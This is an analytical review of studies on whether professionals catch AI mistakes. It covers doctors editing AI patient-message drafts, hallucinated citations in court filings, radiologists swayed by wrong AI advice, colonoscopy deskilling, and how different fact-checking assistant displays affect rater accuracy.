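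Students are imperfect stand-ins for lawyers. Earlier experiments found that law students and judges decide cases differently, sometimes because ideology affects the two groups differently. Nielsen and colleagues argue that this difference matters less for finding facts in a document, which is often a junior lawyer's job. It may matter more that each student used the tool once, without time pressure, for a flat payment of $20. A busy lawyer who has read hundreds of good summaries has much more reason to stop opening the complaints.

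Ability may matter too. Choi and Schwarcz, also cited by Nielsen and colleagues, found that a language model helped weaker students more than stronger ones in law exams, and suggested that it might even hurt the strongest. The reanalysis of the British mammography trial found a similar split between less and more discriminating readers. But exam marks measure what students can produce with a model's help, and are weak evidence of whether they would notice its mistakes.

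### Doctors who edit AI drafts

Biro and colleagues tested how doctors handle faulty AI text in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They asked 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edit them before sending. Four drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child who had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

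In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 doctors reviewed four faulty AI-drafted replies to patients and missed an average of 66.6% of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unchanged.

These figures also imply that, for each faulty draft, at least four doctors edited the text but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as proof of careful checking would have wrongly concluded that those doctors had checked the draft carefully.

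Two of the errors were wrong words in the draft, while the other two became apparent only when a doctor compared the draft with the patient's symptoms. The second kind does not seem to have been much harder to catch. Fifteen doctors missed the ketoacidosis, which was an error of that kind, and the overall average implies that an average of about 13 missed each of the other three, including the misspelled medicine. Four errors are too few for a firm comparison, but the doctors seem to have read even the drafts themselves lightly, so the difficulty of seeing an omission cannot be the whole explanation.

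Every doctor worked with drafts, so the simulation does not show how many would have made the same mistakes without them. Some might well have given outdated vaccination advice anyway. It seems less likely that 15 out of 20 would have missed what Medical Economics calls "textbook signs" of ketoacidosis if they had started from the child's symptoms. The patients were also fictitious, which may have made the doctors less careful than usual.

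Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant. After the task, 18 of the 20 doctors said they trusted the AI, and 15 thought the drafts were safe to use. If faulty drafts are rarer in a clinic than they were in the simulation, doctors will have even less reason to stay alert. But they would also have fewer faulty drafts to catch, so the total number of errors that reach patients could still fall.

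Doctors in real clinics seem less willing to accept AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, including some pilots with real patients. In those pilots, doctors used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of the ones they used. They often felt the drafts eased their burden, although measured time savings were inconsistent. This is evidence against the idea that doctors will send whatever the software writes. However, an edit may change only a message's tone or length, and edit counts don't measure how many errors remain.

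Newer models still produce drafts with gaps. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary-care doctors. The researchers built a tool to compare AI drafts with clinicians' replies. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports that drafts from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three other models often introduced errors and unneeded details and failed to ask relevant follow-up questions. Many also lacked clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026).

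A missing question is particularly easy for an editor to overlook because the reply seems complete without it. The patient then never sends the answer that might have pointed to a blood clot.

The Dartmouth researchers found that correcting a draft can take a doctor longer than writing the reply from scratch. But many of the doctors in the simulation did not make the needed corrections, so when a clinic finds that drafts save time, part of the saving may come from leaving errors unfixed.

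### Do people learn less from summaries?

A reviewer who knows a subject well is more likely to notice when a summary leaves something out. If people learn less from summaries than from sources, reviewers who rely on summaries could gradually lose that advantage. The best-known evidence comes from seven experiments by the marketing researchers Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, in which a total of 10,462 members of the public learned about a topic either from a language model's synthesis or through an ordinary web search.

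*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (abstract reproduced by Digital Scholarship, 2025) reports that people who used a language model had shallower knowledge than those who used web search, even when the core facts were the same. Adding web links to the model's answers did not remove the difference. In one experiment, 1,501 people rated advice that the participants had written, without knowing how each writer had researched it. They found the advice written after using a language model less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy (infoDOCKET, 2025).

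Melumad and Yun attribute this to the work that a web search requires, since people who search have to find sources and put them together themselves. Reading a finished synthesis is easier, and Melumad describes the shallower knowledge as a possible downside of that ease.

How far this applies to professionals is uncertain. The participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, according to PsyPost. A lawyer who could lose a case has a stronger motive to read further, and already knows what a given type of contract should contain. The experiments also measured how deeply people learned, but someone with shallow knowledge might still spot a false statement if they were looking for one.

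Other evidence on learning is mixed. *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, a paper on student writing, describes an experiment in which people researching with ChatGPT reported less mental effort, while those using a search engine engaged more deeply with the material. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large meta-analyses from 2025 linked the use of language models to moderate or large gains in achievement. Students can use a model to practise or ask for explanations, so people who only read its summaries could still learn less despite those gains.

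### Invented citations in court

Court filings show what can happen when nobody checks the source. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. An invented case is among the easiest mistakes to catch in an AI draft because anyone with access to court records can look it up, so when one reaches a judge, the person who filed it most likely never looked it up.

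Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell during the year from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered.

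The fall may be smaller than it looks. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. Adding the 1,390 from the quarterly figures for 2026 gives 2,102, about 230 short of the November total. The difference is probably due to many older decisions being added to the database late, and if so, the figures for recent quarters will rise too.

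None of these counts gives an error rate. The database covers only decisions in which a court dealt with the invented material, and the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger, according to its scope note (quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*). Some go unnoticed, and others come up in courts whose decisions are hard to find. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) notes that state trial courts hear the overwhelming majority of US cases, but their opinions rarely reach the legal database Westlaw.

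Nobody knows, either, how many invented citations people removed before filing, so we can't work out from the 2,334 known cases how often checking fails. The failure rate would be at least 47% if AI tools had put invented citations into 5,000 drafts, but could be as low as 0.2% if they had put them into a million.

Most of the people in the database were representing themselves. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected UK incidents as involving self-represented parties and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. In 114 US cases involving lawyers, Stanford CIS found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. Such lawyers may have fewer colleagues to check their work, but we can't say that they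 check less without knowing how many AI-assisted briefs they file.

To estimate a rate, researchers have to start from all the documents, including those nobody has complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 were invented in 2025 alone. That is one in 755 of all the references audited, but these include references from earlier years, so the rate for 2025 must have been higher. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the invented references, although a reference, like a court case, is easy to look up.

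Software can do much of that looking up. The Free Law Project, where Hicks works, builds free tools that check AI's legal work against court records. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson consider automatic checks in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* But confirming that a case exists doesn't show that it supports the argument. Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering give lawyers sources to check, which helps only if lawyers read them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

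A Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows how a check can remove the visible error and leave the important one. The defendants complained to the judge that the brief against them included quotations and points of law that were made up. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had revised the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they had deleted the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Like the doctors who edited a faulty reply without fixing it, the lawyers had changed the draft without going back to the cases.

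The defendants caught those errors because they had a reason to read the cases. Omissions are harder to catch, even for them. If an AI draft leaves out a decision that would defeat its argument, checking the draft's citations won't reveal the omission. The lawyer who signs the brief will learn of the decision only by redoing the research or hearing about it from the other side.

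## Does expertise protect against an AI's mistakes, and does using AI wear it down?

Expertise should help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes because experts often have their own answer to compare with the AI's. For example, a lawyer who knows a field well may remember a decision that an AI draft left out. Discussions of the subject tend to conflate three claims: that an AI's mistakes sway experts less than novices, that experts' performance falls further when a mistake does sway them because it started higher, and that skills decay when people stop using them. All three could be true, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

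### Wrong advice and experienced radiologists

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for what a mammogram shows and what should happen next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had made up but the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. Imaging Technology News (2023) reports that the suggestions were right on all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong on 12 of the other 40. Sánchez gives the results for three levels of experience, and the most experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average.

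| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the most and least experienced radiologists scored within three percentage points of each other. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists rated five or six of the 12 mammograms correctly, and the least experienced rated two or three. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would therefore see little of the benefit of experience.

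The experiment shows that wrong advice can sway radiologists at every level, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a clinic. The invented AI was wrong on 30% of the later cases, which Sánchez notes is far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Some neighbouring BI-RADS categories lead to the same next step, so a wrong rating need not mean a missed cancer. The table also compares cases with right advice to cases with wrong advice. The right advice probably raised the scores in the first column, so each drop includes the loss of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice.

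Suppose radiologists in a clinic responded to suggestions exactly as those in the experiment did, but the AI was wrong on only 5% of cases. Very experienced radiologists would then rate about 80% of all mammograms correctly, and inexperienced ones about 77%. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, the gap would be almost 10 points. As an AI improves, experience makes less difference to the average score, even if it matters just as much on the cases the AI gets wrong.

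### Doctors with training in AI

Training in how AI fails might add protection that experience alone doesn't give. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models. The course covered what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult or ignore diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors were given the model's original advice. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

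Three doctors then scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because three of the six cases in the flawed group contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult the advice, so the difference would be even larger among those who read it.

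The trial gives good evidence that 20 hours of training is not a sufficient safeguard, but no evidence about whether it helps, because every doctor in the trial had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost 40 points on the flawed cases, or the same 28 as these doctors. The trial also had no group that worked without advice, so doctors given flawed advice may have done no worse than they would have alone.

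The course also taught doctors about language models, not the diseases in the cases. A doctor who knows that models make plausible errors still needs medical knowledge and time to work out whether a particular diagnosis is wrong.

### When the right answer is in plain view

The radiologists and doctors may have followed wrong advice because they could not tell that it was wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) removed that difficulty in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers, with about 20 years' experience on average, a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10. A checklist stated which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw work with only one, which deserved 2, so the mark was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague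 had given the mark and the other half that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

| Mark of 5 out of 10 | Average distance from the correct mark, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (8 deserved) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (2 deserved) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When a mark was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought an AI had made it. The raw difference was 0.20 points. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics raised it to 0.30, and Goulas and colleagues base their reported 22% increase on this adjusted figure. When the mark was too lenient, believing that an AI had given it made no significant difference to how much teachers corrected.

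Overall, teachers made smaller corrections to marks that were too lenient than to marks that were too harsh, whoever had supposedly given them. This is easy to miss in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, which says that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates regardless of the source. The difference was probably partly due to kindness. In their comments, teachers said that they take account of illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances, and one described a pupil whose family would marry them off at 12 if they had to repeat a year.

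Since the checklist gave the teachers the answer, their errors were mostly due to a lack of willingness to correct the AI, not a lack of skill. General trust in AI does not explain the pattern well either, because teachers who trusted the AI should have left its lenient marks unchanged too. People can apparently accept an AI's judgment even when they disapprove of using AI to judge. On a scale from −5 to +5, these teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0, and their average rating of whether this was ethically acceptable was −1.3.

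Goulas and colleagues think that teachers see a strict grader as more competent. In their mediation analysis, beliefs about the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks. But they asked about ability only after the teachers had chosen a mark, so the teachers may have been justifying that choice. The paper also reports that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both situations, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. It is hard to see how a belief in the AI's greater ability could have led teachers to leave its harsh marks alone if most of them did not hold that belief. A simpler possibility is that the AI label made teachers less inclined to be generous. They might readily soften a colleague's strict mark for the pupil's sake but accept a machine's as impartial, though the experiment did not test this.

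The effect was also small, a fifth to a third of a point on a ten-point scale, and the survey covered one exercise with nothing at stake for a real pupil. But these were the easiest possible conditions for catching an error. An AI label does not always change how doctors respond to wrong advice. Sánchez describes an earlier experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

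### How much does experience help?

Years of teaching had no detectable effect on how much teachers deferred to the AI. The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, and little effect among the others. Rigissa Megalokonomou told Monash that the people promoting AI in schools may therefore be the least likely to catch its errors. The paper's conclusion is more cautious because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap.

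This is consistent with the results for radiologists. Reading a mammogram takes knowledge that an inexperienced radiologist lacks, whereas anyone could add up the checklist. Experience seems to help when spotting the error takes knowledge, but it may not help when the reviewer is reluctant to overrule the AI.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people were more likely to adopt it as their own. But doctors became more deferential when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view. The claim that AI mistakes sway experts less than novices has fair support in medicine, though most of it comes from one experiment with 27 radiologists. The same experiment is strong evidence that AI mistakes still sway experts.

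### Do experts have more to lose?

An expert whom AI rarely misleads can still lose more accuracy from its mistakes than a novice, because the expert would have got more of those cases right alone. If *u* is the share of the cases the AI gets wrong that a reviewer would get right unaided, and *p* is the share of those right answers that the AI overturns, the reviewer's loss on these cases is *u* × *p*. This is the *l* of the break-even condition, applied to one reviewer.

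Suppose that, without advice, Dratsch's very experienced radiologists would have rated 80% of the 12 misleading cases correctly and the inexperienced ones 50% (both numbers are invented). The wrong suggestions would then have lowered the experienced group's accuracy by about 34 points (80 minus 45.5) and the inexperienced group's by about 30. The experienced group would have lost more points but a smaller share of its right answers, 43% compared with 60%. If the inexperienced radiologists could have rated 60% correctly without advice, they would have lost more points than the experienced group.

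Settling this requires knowing how reviewers score on the same cases without assistance, and comparing their results with right and wrong suggestions does not show that. The mammography trial in which older detection software seemed to harm the most discriminating readers did have unaided scores, but for only six of those readers. The arithmetic makes this claim plausible, but there is little other evidence for it so far.

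### Colonoscopy on days without AI

Whether experts lose their skill is a separate question from whether AI misleads them, and answering it requires looking at their work when the AI is off. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems now mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

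Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers looked back at examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. All had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

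Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. In The Hospitalist, the researchers said the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

A change in behaviour is plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. But their own study compared two periods, and other things changed between them besides the AI.

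Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. The study included 795 examinations from before the AI was introduced and 1,382 from afterwards, counting those done with and without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that this extra work could have left doctors tired or short of time. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths, so they could not check whether the examinations became hurried. The counts may be a poor measure of workload, though. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations to the first period, and such similar numbers look more like a target than the number of patients each centre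 happened to see.

The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. The results on days with AI give some reason to suspect this. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. If the AI had only made doctors careless when it was off, detection with it on should have been at least as good as before. Either the AI did not make up for what the doctors had stopped doing, or fewer of the later patients had adenomas, which would involve no loss of skill.

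Budzyń and colleagues use the same numbers to warn about randomised trials in which the same doctors switch between working with and without AI. In the later period alone, AI seems to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. If using AI had lowered the unaided figure, such trials would exaggerate its benefit. The warning is fair, but it assumes that AI caused the fall in unaided detection.

The fall was also uneven. Five of the 19 doctors were women, and their detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, roughly two thirds of them seen by the women. The two centres with the highest starting rates fell most. This could be because the best have most to lose, or because the high starting rates were partly luck. The researchers accept that such regression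 to the mean could explain the large falls at those centres.

The doctors found about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in both periods. Advanced adenomas are more likely to become cancer, so whatever the doctors missed was probably less dangerous on average than readers might assume from the headline.

### A trial that found no loss

In June 2026, a Norwegian trial reported no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across.

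| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was removed, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Three of the six doctors improved and three got worse. The lower end of the interval corresponds to a fall of about 5 points, so the trial makes a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

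The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that its influence may fade once doctors stop using it for good. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm. If the Polish doctors had mostly stopped noticing very small adenomas, which would fit the steady number of advanced adenomas, the same change in Norway would not have shown up in the results.

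Pedersen and colleagues also describe a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection over three years of AI use. Doctors with high detection rates improved faster. But ordinary learning over that time could hide a loss of skill. The same is true of the inexperienced Norwegians, whose final phase came on average 17 months after their first. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

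### Lost skill or changed habits?

Even if AI did cause the fall in the Polish study, "disuse" describes it poorly. The doctors did 47% of the study's 1,382 later examinations without AI, so they were still practising unaided every week. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months and thinks a change of habits is more likely. The remedy depends on which happened, because a doctor who has fallen into waiting for the AI's mark might recover as soon as they notice, while one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma needs retraining.

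In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a third possibility, skill reallocation, in which people practise less the part of a task that a tool reliably handles and attend more to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall to the camera. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular work with the AI off. The Polish figures show no sign of a gain elsewhere to offset the fall, but the researchers measured little besides the growths that doctors found.

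In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating, which is more modest than their earlier claim of a genuine change. They also cited evidence from aviation that heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. But pilots may rarely fly by hand for long periods, which is much closer to disuse than anything the Polish doctors experienced. It is reasonable to think that reviewers who work with AI lose skill over time, but this is nearly untested. The evidence of even a short-term drop is one before-and-after study that later work has not reproduced.

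The doctors with long experience in these studies had learned to find adenomas without AI. The inexperienced Norwegians, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when they joined, found more polyps while the AI was on. Once it was off, their odds of finding one were almost the same as at the start (an odds ratio of 1.03, after adjusting for which doctors did the examinations), so using the AI had not measurably improved their unaided skill. Doctors who have AI from their first examination may never build the unaided skill that experienced doctors are said to be losing, but neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study included any such doctors.

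## Which forms of AI help let people catch an AI's errors?

Experience and training only partly protect reviewers from an AI's mistakes, so what the AI shows them matters. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much this matters by changing what their fact-checking assistant displayed while keeping the model and the sentences the same.

### The fact-checking experiments

The raters had to decide whether a sentence written by Gemini was accurate. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct.

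To build the AI fact-checker, the researchers trained another version of Gemini on examples that people had written. The fact-checker breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains whether they support each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that gave this verdict as the model's confidence, which predicted fairly well how often the model was right.

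The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while unaided raters were right on 75.1%. The researchers recruited these raters online without selecting for fact-checking skill. Sophie Bridgers, one of the lead researchers, calls this arrangement a sandwich in the talk *Scalable Oversight*, because the AI is a better fact-checker than the raters but a worse one than the experts. It imitates a situation in which people supervise an AI that outperforms them, but researchers can still use the experts' labels to score the result.

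The AI did much worse when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of its runs agreed, its verdicts were right 60.5% of the time. The most common answer among several unaided raters was right on 71.3% of these sentences. The main experiments therefore tested whether people could get useful help from a model less accurate than they were.

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people, rated these sentences. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw those results and the quotations the AI had selected from them as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence score. The last group saw two AI outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Everyone who had AI help also read several warnings that the help could be misleading.

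| What raters saw | Correct on all 280 sentences | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

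The 45% was calculated from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives the unaided score as 69.3%, but the separate scores for right and wrong verdicts fit 67.3%.

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It added 8 points when the AI's verdict was right and did not detectably lower accuracy when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict nearly doubled the gain when the verdict was right, but lowered accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. Shi and colleagues found a similar loss when raters saw candidate answers from Sonnet. Showing the verdict with a confidence score, but no evidence or reasoning, also significantly lowered accuracy when the verdict was wrong.

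Evidence probably helped raters because the AI could reach a wrong verdict from sound material. Jain and colleagues' software checked that every quotation appeared in the search results, so a rater could read an accurate quotation and draw a better conclusion from it than the AI had. But they sorted the sentences only by whether the final verdict was right, and did not check how often the evidence itself was misleading. Raters might do much worse when it is.

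All forms of help made raters slower, and evidence slowed them more than most, so part of the gain could have come from spending longer on each sentence. There is some reason to doubt this, because the researchers also offered an unaided group a bonus, equal to their hourly pay, for at least 80% accuracy. These raters worked more slowly too, but their accuracy rose only to 68.9%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

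The bonus gave raters a stronger motive to be right, but it did not stop them from following wrong verdicts either. It raised unaided accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%, but with the same bonus, raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters.

### How far the result goes

The statistical support for showing people evidence is fairly weak. With nine forms of help to compare, chance alone would produce at least one difference this strong in roughly a fifth of such experiments. The lack of a significant loss also doesn't prove that evidence is harmless. Judging by the uncertainty in the other groups' results, a true loss of about 5 points on sentences with wrong verdicts would still fit the data. Some other groups, which saw either a verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict, had losses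 of up to about 8 points that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The raters were also not experts, and a professional fact-checker might find the quotations without help. Each rater judged one sentence at a time, whereas someone reviewing a long report must first decide which sentences to check. The scores combine results for true and false sentences, so they do not show how many more false sentences the raters caught.

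In some settings, people would be more accurate on average if they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence. Outside the low-confidence group, the AI was right on about 92% of the sentences. If raters gained and lost as much on those as they did on the 280, evidence alone would raise their accuracy by about 8 points, and evidence with the reasoning and verdict by about 12. But the AI can already give most of those answers without people. If people are there to catch the other 8%, they need help that preserves their own judgement.

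### Sending people the doubtful sentences

Jain and colleagues also used the AI's confidence to decide whether it or people should rate each sentence. They kept the AI's verdict on 1,638 sentences and used people's most common answer on the other 280. With unaided raters, accuracy over all 1,918 sentences rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. With raters who saw evidence, it rose to 91.3%, or about 69 more sentences rated correctly than by the AI alone.

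Practice probably accounts for some of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% used ratings from the first round, when the task was new to everyone, while the 91.3% came from a later round that people from all the earlier experiments could join. In a still later round, routing reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with evidence. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the result.

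Routing has a larger weakness for catching the AI's mistakes. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 wrong verdicts were on sentences where its confidence was high enough to keep the verdict, so raters could not correct them, however good the evidence was.

The last round also tested whether help remains useful as people improve. Unaided raters now scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Some of the rise may have occurred because people who are good at a task are more willing to repeat it. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence score, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those without help.

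Better raters, like experts, get more answers right on their own, so an AI assistant can lead them to change more right answers to wrong ones. A company that tests an assistant on new staff and keeps it for years could therefore end up with one that makes them less accurate than they would be without it. The company would notice only if it kept a few people working unaided for comparison.

### Judging first

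A company may not want to hide its AI's verdicts, since people do better when they see correct ones. It could instead require reviewers to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an easy answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion, with 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but on a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button.

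| Group | Found the right ingredient, all meals | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | About 40% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | About 72% | 8% |
| Suggestion after a forcing step | 57% | About 67% | 27% |

The paper gives the first and last columns, and the middle one can be calculated from them. The forcing steps more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, but people without any AI still did far better on the meals where the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, people seem to have done about 5 points worse with the steps. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise points out that people who rely less on wrong advice also rely less on right advice.

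The gain and the loss roughly cancelled here because the AI was wrong so often. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong on 10% of meals, the forcing steps would lower average accuracy by almost 3 points. They could still be worthwhile if the AI's rare mistakes were serious enough.

Answering first was one of the three steps, and the researchers pooled the results from all three. They found no significant differences between the steps, but the study was not designed to show how well answering first works alone. The benefit may also depend on the person. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy hard thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. The second increase could be chance.

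Users must also tolerate the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In the meal experiment, people rated systems with a forcing step as somewhat more complex, but not significantly less appealing. Those who most wanted to use the system again tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that chooses a design by user preference may pick the more dangerous one.

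Later evidence on cognitive forcing is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists it as a positive influence. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent, and *Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

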